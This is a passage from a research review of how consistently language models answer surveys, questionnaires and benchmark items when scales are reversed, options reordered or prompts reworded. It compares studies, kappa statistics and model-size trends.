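For nearly all models, fewer questions were fully robust on longer scales, such as ten points instead of four. Rupprecht and colleagues therefore recommend shorter scales for reproducible results. But their criterion counts a one-step move as a failure on either scale, although it is a much smaller change on a ten-point scale than on a four-point one. A measure that accounts for how far an answer moves, such as ordinal alpha, might show a smaller difference between long and short scales.

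Models also chose the middle option more often on longer scales. With eleven options, every model except Llama 3.2 1B favoured the middle one. The middle option keeps its position when the scale is reversed, so a low flip rate on such a scale is weak evidence that the model reads the options.

### Larger models and reworded scales

A scale with an even number of points avoids this problem. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, used 180 questions on four-point scales from a collection of international opinion surveys. They asked five large models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, each question three times at temperature zero. In one version, 1 meant "very important" and 4 meant "not at all important"; the other version reversed the numbering. They also varied whether the model had to reply with a number or the full text of the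 option. *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* (2023) had earlier used similar ascending and descending scales with seven points.

All five models gave significantly different answers when only the format changed. To judge the size of these shifts, Khan and colleagues rescaled the answers to run from 0 to 1 and compared the shifts with differences between the populations of 15 countries. The shifts were often larger than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114. Reversing the scale could therefore change which country a model appears to resemble most.

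The shifts may be even larger than reported, because Khan and colleagues' formula multiplies each mean by its condition's share of the answers before subtracting one from the other. With two conditions of equal size, this gives half the ordinary difference between the means.

Kandlinger, Ma and colleagues (2026) changed the scales more thoroughly in *Do LLMs Give Consistent Opinions?*, a paper for an EMNLP workshop that October. They gave each of 1,235 opinion questions five reworded scales and six option orders, in four label formats. They tested eight open-weight models from four families, in both base and instruction-tuned form.

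The base models were very unstable. They tended to pick early options, their answers changed with the labels, and they often failed to follow the format. Some gave opposite answers to the same question. Instruction tuning cut the variance of the answers by about half, but the base models were so unstable that even this large improvement doesn't show the tuned models are stable enough for survey research.

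The base models preferred early options, but the nine instruction-tuned models that Rupprecht and colleagues tested preferred late ones. A researcher therefore shouldn't assume the direction of the bias when choosing a single "safe" order for the scale.

Labels also made the instruction-tuned models less consistent when the options appeared in random order. Kandlinger and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of linking each label to its option. In a shuffled scale, for instance, "A" may stand for a moderate answer and "B" for an extreme one. Removing the labels is an easy fix if the software can match the text of the reply to an option.

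### A personality questionnaire for GPT-4 Turbo

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LMLPA*, gave GPT-4 Turbo the Big Five Inventory, a personality questionnaire with 44 statements and a five-point agreement scale. They reversed the options and compared the two sets of answers, which had a Cohen's weighted kappa of 0.40.

They then rewrote the questionnaire as open questions beginning "To what extent do you ...". The model had to write a sentence containing "always", "often", "sometimes", "rarely" or "never", and the researchers reversed the order of these words in the prompt. The weighted kappa between the words the model chose under the two orders was 0.73, with an interval from 0.55 to 0.91.

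The model chose a different word for eight of the 44 questions. One of these differences was a recoding problem. When asked how far it generates disrespectful text, GPT-4 Turbo wrote in one version that it never does so and in the other that it always strives to be respectful. These answers mean the same thing, but a parser that looked only for the frequency word would have recorded the largest possible change, because "never" and "always" are at opposite ends of the scale. The researchers corrected this case by hand before calculating kappa.

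We can't attribute the rise from 0.40 to 0.73 solely to the difference between closed and open questions, because the statements, the scale and the task all changed, and the researchers rewrote many statements to suit a language model. The model ran at temperature zero, but without repeated runs of the same prompt we can't tell how much of the disagreement came from the order of the options.

### Why shifts in the mean can be large or small

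Two recent studies suggest very different effects of reversal. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) reversed the scale for half of their samples in *Beyond Marginal Distributions* and found that the mean answer moved by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. In *AuAu*, the benchmark for authoritarian leanings, reversal changed the average result across models by only 0.03.

Williams and colleagues had Phi-3 Mini answer World Values Survey questions while playing members of ten groups, such as liberals or Germans. They describe the model, which dates from 2024, as having 3.5 billion parameters. They also tested OpinionGPT, which consists of versions of the same model trained further on Reddit posts from such groups. The table shows some of the mean answers after recoding.

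| Simulated group | Method | Original scale | Reversed scale | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | Role in the prompt | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Conservatives | Role in the prompt | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Liberals | OpinionGPT | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| People from the Middle East | OpinionGPT | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.28 |

The means fell in all ten groups, which again suggests a preference for options near the end of the list. At least a fifth of the answers would have to change to shift the mean by 0.20, because an answer can move by at most 1. If each change were a single step on a four-point scale, the minimum would be 60%.

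Reversing the scale also changed how the groups compared. In OpinionGPT, the mean for the Middle East was higher than that for liberals on the original scale but lower on the reversed one. These means combine questions on many subjects, so they don't describe any group's views, but reversal could easily change a comparison on a single subject too.

The figure of 0.03 in *AuAu* appears to refer to the authoritarian response rate, the share of answers that take the authoritarian side, rather than to an average position on the scale. A move from "strongly disagree" to "disagree" doesn't affect this rate. The 95% interval for the change ran from −0.06 to 0.13, so a rise of more than ten percentage points is also compatible with the data.

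The design of the questionnaires matters more. They include statements that favour authoritarianism and statements that oppose it, so a preference for the last option can cancel out in the overall score. This happens, for example, if a model always picks the last option on 40 statements, 20 of each kind, regardless of their content.

| | "Agree" comes last | "Disagree" comes last |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritarian answers to the 20 statements in favour | 20 | 0 |
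| Authoritarian answers to the 20 statements against | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 20 | 20 |

All 40 answers move from one end of the scale to the other, but the authoritarian response rate stays the same. For the World Values Survey questions, Williams and colleagues scored every answer by its position on the original scale, so a preference for late options shifted all the means in the same direction.

Mixed statements are good practice for estimating a model's overall leaning, because they keep this bias from skewing the average. For the same reason, the average can't show whether individual answers are stable. The two results could also differ because *AuAu* tested 17 models, many larger and newer than Phi-3 Mini.

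*AuAu* also reports a correlation of 0.93 between the models' rates with the original and the reversed options. This supports comparisons between models, since those with high rates in one order tended to have high rates in the other. But the correlation too is little evidence of how a model answers a particular statement.

### Averaging the two directions

If a model's answers depend on the direction of the scale, researchers can use both directions and average the results. For this reason, Williams and colleagues kept the reversed scale for half of their samples. Andersen and Dichas did something similar with a Norwegian version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which has 30 items on care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity.

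Six open-weight models received the questionnaire under four conditions. Each prompt contained either one item or the whole questionnaire, and "1" was either the low or the high end of a six-point scale. The conditions with the whole questionnaire failed. In those conditions, only Gemma 4 E4B, a small 2026 model, produced readable answers in both scale directions, and only for 27 of 32 items with the original scale and 19 with the reversed one.

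For single items, the score was an average of the six numbers, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. This brings the midpoint problem back, even though a six-point scale has no middle option. A model that gives all six numbers the same probability scores 3.5, which recoding leaves unchanged (7 − 3.5 = 3.5), so it would look perfectly stable under reversal.

A model that always scores 3.5 would also resemble human respondents on three of the moral foundations. Each foundation has six items, so the model would get 21 points on each. The 1,282 Norwegians in the comparison sample averaged 21.6 for loyalty, 22.0 for authority and 20.0 for purity. They scored higher on care and fairness, at about 27 each.

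Andersen and Dichas tested six models with two control items, one that an attentive person should rate low and one that they should rate high. To pass, a model had to score at most 3 on the first and at least 4 on the second, as 92.2% of the Norwegian respondents did. Three of the models failed even with the original scale. Qwen3 8B, a 2025 model, passed with a probability of 99% on the original scale but only 30% on the reversed one. Andersen and Dichas take this as a sign that it was responding more to the numbers than to the words.

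Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen3 14B passed with the answer scale in both directions, but their moral profiles still changed. The table gives each profile's squared distance from the Norwegian average, adjusted for how much people vary on each foundation and how the foundations are related. Lower values are closer to the average.

| Model | Original scale | Reversed scale | Average of the two profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
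| Gemma 4 E4B | 5.42 | 2.80 | 3.65 |
| Qwen3 14B | 8.98 | 4.42 | 6.26 |

Both models appear about twice as close to Norwegians with the reversed scale. For Gemma 4 E4B, reversing the scale changed the distance more than the instruction the researchers were studying, which was to answer as an ordinary Norwegian survey respondent. That instruction reduced the distance of the model's averaged profile from 3.65 to 2.05.

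Averaging the profiles also makes the models look slightly more human. The mean of Gemma's two distances is 4.11, yet its averaged profile has a distance of 3.65, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. For squared distances of this kind:

distance of the average = average of the distances − (distance between the two profiles)/4

The distance between Gemma's two profiles must therefore be about 4 × (4.11 − 3.65) = 1.84, or half the distance between its averaged profile and the Norwegians. Qwen3 14B's two profiles are about 1.76 apart.

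Andersen and Dichas claim only that the average doesn't depend on which direction a researcher chooses, not that it is closer to the truth than the result from either direction. They also restrict it to models that pass the control items both times. Without that restriction, a model that always picks the first-listed end would score 1 in one direction and 6 in the other, and its average of 3.5 would look like a moderate opinion. Publishing both results next to the average lets readers distinguish such a model from one that gives moderate answers in both directions.

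### How consistent people are

When a model stands in for survey respondents, perfect stability may be the wrong target. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* compared nine models, most of them released in 2026, with human data. Each model simulated up to 512 people at a time. The researchers work for Artificial Societies, a synthetic-survey company, so they have a commercial interest in the subject, although many of their results reflect poorly on such simulations.

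One of the human datasets includes a personality questionnaire that repeats some items word for word. People gave the same answer both times in about 73% of cases. Simulated people did so in from 54% of cases with Qwen3.8-27B to 99% with Gemma 4 31B, and seven of the nine models were more consistent than the humans. On value questions with different wordings, people's answers agreed about 85% of the time. Llama 4 Scout's answers agreed 90% of the time, and those of the other eight models agreed 100% of the time.

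If people match their own answers only 73% of the time when nothing changes, a simulation with 95% agreement under a reversed scale is more consistent than the people it represents. The human repeat rate is the better benchmark for such a simulation. This argument doesn't apply when the model itself is being studied.

High agreement between repeated answers can also hide contradictions. Llama 4 Scout repeated its answers about 93% of the time, but in about 21% of cases it gave contradictory answers, such as agreeing with two opposing personality statements. Humans did so in about 8% of cases.

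To test reversal, the benchmark uses a question from the 2024 American National Election Studies about how much attention people pay to politics. Reversing the options lowered the share of people choosing the first answer category by about 4.4 percentage points. The table shows the change in that category for four of the models.

| Respondents | Change after reversal (percentage points) |
|---|---|
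| People | −4.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | +0.5 |
| Mistral Small 2603 | −10.6 |

The effect was larger in Mistral Small than in humans, and barely present in the other three models. These results come from a single question. The figures are also net changes in a share, so opposite changes may have cancelled out.

### Whether stable answers predict behaviour

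Stability under reversal would be more valuable if a model's questionnaire answers also predicted its behavior elsewhere. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* tested this with eight open-weight models released in 2024 and 2025, from the Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS families. The researchers gave them a long and a short questionnaire on values, and a long and a short one on personality. They presented every scale in both directions and averaged the answers.

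For comparison, the researchers measured how the models respond to ordinary requests. They used 104 real queries, such as requests for personal advice, each with five prepared responses. Earlier research with 681 people had established which values and traits the responses express. The researchers calculated the probability that each model would write each response and used these probabilities to rank the values and traits. The table shows the average rank correlations.

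| Comparison | Values | Personality traits |
|---|---|---|
| Long and short questionnaire | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Long questionnaire and response probabilities | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Short questionnaire and response probabilities | 0.28 | 0.11 |

The questionnaires agree well with each other but poorly with the responses. The researchers suggest that questionnaire items make it obvious which trait they measure, so a model can recognise the trait and answer all the related items in a similar, socially desirable way. When they rewrote the items to make the trait less obvious, the answers became less consistent.

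The questionnaires and the prepared responses show some connection in humans, since people tended to rate a response as closer to their own thinking when it matched their questionnaire profile. This partly answers the objection that the two measure different things. A stronger objection is that the probability of a prepared response is only a substitute for behaviour, since a model may rarely write anything like it. The correlations for personality are also imprecise because each one ranks only five traits.

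*AuAu* compared models' authoritarian response rates on questionnaires with their rates on realistic writing tasks, such as drafting a policy statement. Across 14 models, the correlation between the two rates was 0.01 for closed questions. Sensitivity to option order can't explain such a low correlation. If we treat the correlation of 0.93 between the rates under the two option orders as a measure of reliability, the correlation between questionnaires and writing tasks could still have been as high as √0.93, or about 0.96.

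With only 14 models, the interval for the correlation runs from −0.47 to 0.61, so a moderate relationship remains possible. Rates on the writing tasks were also low for every model, which left little variation to predict. Free-text answers to the same statements were better predictors, with a correlation of 0.65, but that interval is also wide, from 0.02 to 0.91.

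## How agreement changes with model size and elicitation method

Larger models generally give more consistent answers across versions of a question. The size of the improvement depends on the elicitation method, and on some tasks larger models are no more consistent than small ones.

### Eight methods and three size groups

Ahnert and colleagues compared how ten model configurations simulated participants in four political surveys. The configurations came from eight open-weight models from 2024 and 2025: Llama 3 with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, OLMo 2 with 1, 7 and 32 billion, and Qwen 3 with 8 and 32 billion. Each Qwen model ran both with and without reasoning.

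| Survey | People | Questions | Options |
|---|---|---|---|
| American National Election Study, 2016 | 4,270 | 1, on vote choice | 3 |
| German Longitudinal Election Study, 2017 | 1,976 | 1, on vote choice | 9 |
| German Longitudinal Election Study, 2025 | 6,771 | 1, on vote choice | 10 |
| American Trends Panel, 2021 | 500 | 7, on social and cultural change | 5, ordered |

The next table shows the mean Fleiss's kappa across the study's four versions of the options: written out or labelled, in original or reversed order. The last column gives the change from the smallest models to the largest.

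| Elicitation method | 1–3B | 7–8B | 32–70B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended classification | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.76 | +0.56 |
| Restricted choice | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.74 | +0.56 |
| Restricted reasoning | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.69 | +0.54 |
| Open-ended distribution | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.69 | +0.55 |
| Verbalized distribution | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.60 | +0.53 |
| First-token restricted | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.53 | +0.46 |
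| Answer prefix | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.32 | +0.21 |
| First-token probabilities | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.27 | −0.07 |

Kappa rises from 0.18 in the smallest models to 0.74 in the largest with restricted choice, which forces the model to output a permitted option. It doesn't rise when first-token probabilities are used. Ahnert and colleagues take the token methods' low agreement as a sign of bias towards certain options, such as A. If "A" is the most probable first token in both orders, reversing the options changes the answer.

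The elicitation method can affect agreement more than model size does. A researcher can expect a lower kappa from first-token probabilities with a model of 32 to 70 billion parameters (0.27) than from restricted choice with a model of 7 to 8 billion (0.49).

Open-ended classification has the highest kappas, but it has an advantage in this comparison because the model writes its free reply without seeing the options. Changing the options can therefore affect only the second step, in which the model matches its reply to an option. Free replies also take far more computing time, which is one reason Ahnert and colleagues recommend trying restricted methods first.

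### What the averages combine

Because the items are simulated people, a high kappa means that each person mostly gets the same answer across versions. The four surveys cover about 13,500 people but only ten questions, so the table is weak evidence about how stable the models' answers would be on other subjects.

Excluding results with more than 10% invalid answers also affects the averages. Token methods produced more invalid answers, especially with reasoning models, so the averages in one row may not cover the same models and surveys. The 0.34 for the smallest models could come from a few favourable results that were not excluded, so it does not reliably show that small models are more stable than large ones under this method. The restricted choice row is easier to trust because the method is designed to prevent invalid answers.

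The size groups differ in their mix of model families too. The smallest group contains one Llama and one OLMo model, while half of the configurations in each of the other groups are Qwen. Ahnert and colleagues also estimated how far each model's kappa lies above or below that of Llama 3.1 8B, adjusting for method and survey. They express this difference in standard deviations of the kappas within a survey.

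| Family | 1–3B | 7–8B | 32–70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | −0.48 | 0 | 0.97 |
| OLMo 2 | −1.31 | −0.39 | 0.85 |
| Qwen 3 | – | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| Qwen 3 with reasoning | – | 0.82 | 1.07 |

Agreement rises with model size in every family. But agreement is 0.95 higher for Qwen 3 8B than for OLMo 2 7B, which is almost as large as the difference between Llama's 8B and 70B models.

Leaving out Qwen changes where most of the rise occurs. With all ten configurations, the average increases by 1.14 from the smallest group to the middle one and by 0.70 from the middle group to the largest. With only Llama and OLMo, the increases are 0.70 and 1.11. The total is about 1.8 either way, so the mix of model families doesn't explain the overall trend.

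### Whether simulated voters should be perfectly stable

Ahnert and colleagues doubt that perfect agreement is desirable, because a model that predicts the same vote in every version of the prompt may be too confident about people whose votes are hard to predict. In the 2016 survey, the hardest people to predict included a strong Democrat from California who reported voting for Trump and an extremely conservative Republican from Texas who reported voting for Clinton.

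This is a good argument when the model picks its answers at random according to their probabilities. Suppose 70% of the people who fit a description vote for Clinton, and the model picks Clinton 70% of the time. Two of its answers will then match only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), which is not a fault. However, repeating a single version of the question would also give 58% agreement, so agreement below 58% between versions would still point to an effect of the format.

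The argument is weaker when the researcher takes the most probable option, which five of the eight methods allow. Clinton would be the most probable option at either 70% or 60%, so uncertainty about the person shouldn't change the answer.

The most stable method isn't necessarily the best for simulating a population. Verbalized distribution, in which the model writes a probability for every option, came closest overall to the distribution of human answers within groups such as women or residents of a state. Its kappa for the largest models was 0.60, compared with 0.74 for restricted choice.

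### A clinical task with no overall gain

*Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (Murin, 2026) found no overall gain from a larger model on one set of questions. Two OpenAI models from March 2026, GPT-5.4 nano and the larger GPT-5.4, answered 17 questions about each of 1,500 hospital discharge summaries, such as whether the patient had an acute kidney injury. The possible answers were "yes", "no" and "not documented". Murin requested the same information with three prompts: one in continuous prose, one that told the model to quote evidence first, and one laid out as a questionnaire.

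The median Cohen's kappa between prompts was 0.69 for GPT-5.4 nano and 0.68 for GPT-5.4. For a typical question, the larger model's kappa was 0.02 lower, with an interval from 0.08 lower to 0.04 higher. But the larger model's kappa was much higher on some questions and much lower on others.

| Question | Change in kappa with the larger model | Change after merging "no" and "not documented" |
|---|---|---|
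| Cognitive impairment | +0.42 | +0.19 |
| Goals of care | +0.16 | +0.01 |
| Cardiac rehabilitation referral | −0.30 | +0.17 |
| Palliative care consultation | −0.38 | +0.09 |
| Acute kidney injury | −0.40 | +0.06 |

When Murin merged "no" with "not documented", the median kappa rose to 0.81 for GPT-5.4 nano and 0.91 for GPT-5.4 (last column). The larger model was more consistent about whether a summary reported a finding, but slightly less consistent about whether the summary ruled the finding out or didn't mention it. Size seemed not to matter in the original scores because these two effects roughly cancelled out.

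Murin acknowledges that merging categories automatically removes some disagreements. It also changes the agreement expected by chance, and the models might have answered differently if the prompt had offered only two options. Even so, the result shows that a size trend can depend on which distinctions models have to make between answer options.

On another question in the same study, the larger model was clearly more stable. When asked to choose the main reason for admission from 47 categories, GPT-5.4 gave the same answer under two prompts for about 88% of summaries. GPT-5.4 nano did so for 68% to 74% of summaries, although its sample was larger.

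Before the main test, an automated procedure rewrote the questionnaire prompt because its answers often differed from those to the other two prompts. The procedure appears to have used answers from the smaller model, GPT-5.4 nano, so the prompts may suit that model better and may have helped it in the main test.

### Accuracy losses on three benchmarks

Larger models looked less robust on one benchmark in *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, February 2026). The study tested 23 models with about 0.3 to 235 billion parameters. It replaced words with synonyms or rearranged sentences, for example from active to passive, and measured how far each model's score fell.

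Replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU by an average of 7.7 percentage points, and rearranging sentences lowered it by 1.6. Larger models lost more from synonyms, with a correlation of 0.84 between the loss and the logarithm of model size. Larger models lost less on SQuAD, which asks models to find answers in a passage (correlation −0.47), and on AMEGA, a set of open clinical questions (−0.67).

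The MMLU result is misleading, because the smallest models had little accuracy to lose. Llama 3.2 1B answered 25.7% of the original questions correctly, about what random guessing would achieve with four options, and lost 0.9 points. It helps to divide each loss by the model's accuracy above 25%:

| Model | Original accuracy | Loss from synonyms (percentage points) | Loss as a share of accuracy above 25% |
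|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 38.8% | 2.7 | 20% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 57.2% | 5.7 | 18% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71.2% | 8.7 | 19% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.5% | 9.5 | 18% |
| Qwen3 4B | 66.0% | 9.7 | 24% |
| Qwen3 30B | 77.2% | 8.4 | 16% |
| Qwen3 235B | 85.5% | 9.4 | 16% |

With this adjustment, the loss is nearly constant across the Gemma family and smaller in the larger Qwen models. The adjustment is rough, but it removes most of the evidence that larger models are less robust on MMLU.

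Some of the new wordings also changed more than style. In one example from Kostić and colleagues, "hierarchy of needs" became "ladder of necessities" and "homeostatic regulation" became "equilibrium regulation". A model could reasonably do worse without the standard psychological terms. These accuracy losses also don't show how many individual answers changed.

### Three ways to score questions about values

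Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, gave models 206 questions from the World Values Survey. The models dated from 2024 or earlier and included Llama 3 with 3 to 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 3 to 72 billion. The researchers varied the style of the prompt, the labels of the options and the order in which the labels were assigned. They compared three elicitation methods:

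- **Token:** the probability of each option's label, such as "A"
- **Sequence:** the probability of the whole answer, such as "A. Strongly agree", adjusted for its length
- **Text:** the most common answer in ten written replies.

In the tests by Shen and colleagues, larger models changed their answers less under all three methods. This seems to conflict with the flat first-token row in the table from Ahnert and colleagues, but Shen and colleagues always labelled the options, so the token method always compared labels. Ahnert and colleagues also used versions without labels, in which the first token might be the start of a candidate's name. Shen and colleagues also averaged over three prompt styles before measuring the effect of labels and order, which smooths out some of the variation.

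Even within one method, results can depend on which token is read for each answer letter. A letter with a space before it is a different token from the same letter without one, and some models put most of the probability on the version with the space. Shen and colleagues counted both versions. Reading only the wrong one could change more than half of a model's answers.

The sequence method was the most stable on average, but a method can be stable because it responds too little to the prompt. When Shen and colleagues told models to answer as someone from a particular country, the text answers of Llama 3.1 70B and some other models moved less towards that country's survey results than their token probabilities did.

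### Why larger models might be more stable

**Fewer format failures.** Small models follow formatting instructions less reliably, and a change of prompt can make the problem worse. In *Measuring Stability Beyond Accuracy in Small Open-Source Medical Large Language Models* (2026), Meditron3 8B performed fairly well with one prompt and produced no output with another. Format failures can't be the whole explanation, because kappa still rose from 0.18 to 0.74 under restricted choice, which forces the model to give a valid answer. Restricted choice may hide some failures, though, since a small model that hasn't understood the task still has to choose something.

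A small change in probability can reverse an answer only if the top two options are nearly tied. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) tested six models on questions in French before and after small changes to the text. In every model, correct answers became incorrect most often where the top two options had been closest. Shen and colleagues found that most base models changed their answers more often than the instruction-tuned versions, even though the base models' probabilities shifted less, which suggests that their options were closer together.

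Suppose, for example, that a positive score means "agree" and a negative score means "disagree", and that one option order adds 1 to the score and the other subtracts 1. The answer then changes whenever the original score is between −1 and 1. The table assumes that the scores are normally distributed around zero.

| Standard deviation of the scores | Answers that change | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | −0.37 |
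| 3 | 26% | 0.48 |

The order has exactly the same effect on both models' scores, but the second model looks far more stable because it has stronger preferences. If larger models have stronger preferences, their kappa could rise without any reduction in position bias. Ok and colleagues found that more accurate models change their answers less often, which fits this explanation, but confirming it would require comparing the score gaps in small and large models.

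Kappa also rises if a model spreads its answers more evenly, because chance agreement falls. Larger models were better at predicting individual votes in the two German surveys, so they may have varied their answers more from person to person instead of predicting the same party for most of them.

If observed agreement stayed the same, a rise in kappa from 0.49 to 0.74 would require chance disagreement (1 − P_e) to nearly double (0.51/0.26 = 1.96). For example, P_e could fall from 0.70 to 0.41. That is possible if the smaller models choose one candidate for about 80% of people and the larger ones use all three options. A rise from 0.18 to 0.74 would require chance disagreement to more than triple, which is harder to explain this way. The kappa table doesn't give observed or chance agreement, so we can't tell from it how much of the trend comes from answer frequencies.

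The gap between Qwen 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B can't come from size. It may come from training, since instruction tuning made a large difference in the study by Kandlinger and colleagues. Reasoning may matter as well. In the regression by Ahnert and colleagues, turning on reasoning raised Qwen 3 8B's agreement by 0.26, compared with 0.36 for switching to the 32B model without reasoning. But in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), which tests models that score robots' attempts at a task, reasoning made GPT-5.1 more robust to paraphrased instructions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 less robust.

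The same study provides the clearest evidence against a general size trend. Within both the Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 families, larger models tended to be more sensitive to paraphrase, measured by how often a reworded instruction moved a score across the boundary between failure and success. A small model that scores nearly everything on one side of that boundary would look robust, so the frequencies of the scores matter here too.

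### What a clean test would hold fixed

The best test of size would compare several models from one family that were trained on the same data and instruction-tuned in the same way. Models that share a family name often don't meet these conditions. The three Llama models that Ahnert and colleagues used come from releases 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, and the three OLMo 2 models came out at different times between November 2024 and April 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 nano may also differ in more than size.

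Faghih and colleagues come closest to testing how model size and elicitation method affect agreement. They gave paraphrased questions to six Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, with and without long reasoning. Larger models were more accurate and more consistent, and so were models that reasoned before answering. But these questions had correct answers, and a model that gets nearly everything right will give mostly the same answer to each paraphrase. A similar test with opinion questions would remove this link between accuracy and consistency.

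Comparing accuracy and consistency across unrelated models is less informative. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* reports a correlation of 0.79 between the two among models with more than 15 billion parameters. Among smaller models, the less capable ones tended to be more consistent, probably in part because some chose the same option every time.

The test would also need to hold the following fixed:

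- the items, the answer options and the human-checked versions
- the elicitation method, ideally with one that produces very few invalid answers at every size
- the decoding settings and the number of repeated calls for every version.

Repeated calls are necessary because random variation doesn't reliably shrink as models get larger. Rupprecht and colleagues found that smaller models varied more when the prompt stayed the same. But *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) repeated each prompt five times at temperature zero and found that Gemma 2 9B was more consistent than GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B.

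*Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2024) offers a formal way to separate the effect of changing a prompt from the variation between replies to the same prompt. The method samples several replies to the original prompt and several to the changed one. It compares the similarity among the original replies with their similarity to the new replies, then calculates how often a difference that large would arise by chance. The method suits free text. For closed questions, a researcher can compare the answer frequencies directly.

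Each reply appears in many pairs, so the pairs aren't independent. A researcher who adapts this test should shuffle whole replies between the two prompts, not individual similarity scores. They should also report the effect size, since even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant with enough samples.

Where probabilities are available, the results should include the gap in probability between each model's top two options alongside agreement. If the larger model changes its answer less often than the smaller one on items where their gaps are similar, stronger preferences can't explain the whole difference in agreement.

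### Frontier models of late 2026

A limited search in October 2026 found no published Fleiss's kappa across equivalent versions for the latest frontier models. The nearest figures measure something else:

| Study | Models | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) | GPT-5.4 | "Excess agreement" between two calls | 0.272 with the same prompt, 0.248 with a paraphrase |
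| *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Fleiss's kappa over three identical runs | 0.76, 0.92 and 0.91 |
| *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) | Claude Opus 4.7 | Kappa with human labels under five prompts | 0.64 to 0.79 |
| *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) | Four models | Change in overall answer rates after paraphrasing | No statistically reliable change |

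In the most relevant result, paraphrasing the prompt lowered GPT-5.4's agreement by only 0.024 compared with repeating it, and the two intervals overlap. This suggests that wording had little effect beyond ordinary variation between calls, at least on that task.

The kappas from identical runs are repeat baselines, so they don't measure the effect of wording. Prompts can agree equally well with human labels and still disagree with each other, because each may lead to errors on different items. Similar overall rates don't show that prompts agree either, since changes in opposite directions cancel out.

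Ok and colleagues compared individual answers from a recent model, GPT-6.1 Sol, and found that reordering the options changed the answers no more often than repeating the question. However, they used exam questions and reported flip rates rather than kappa, so their result can't extend the kappa table to newer models.
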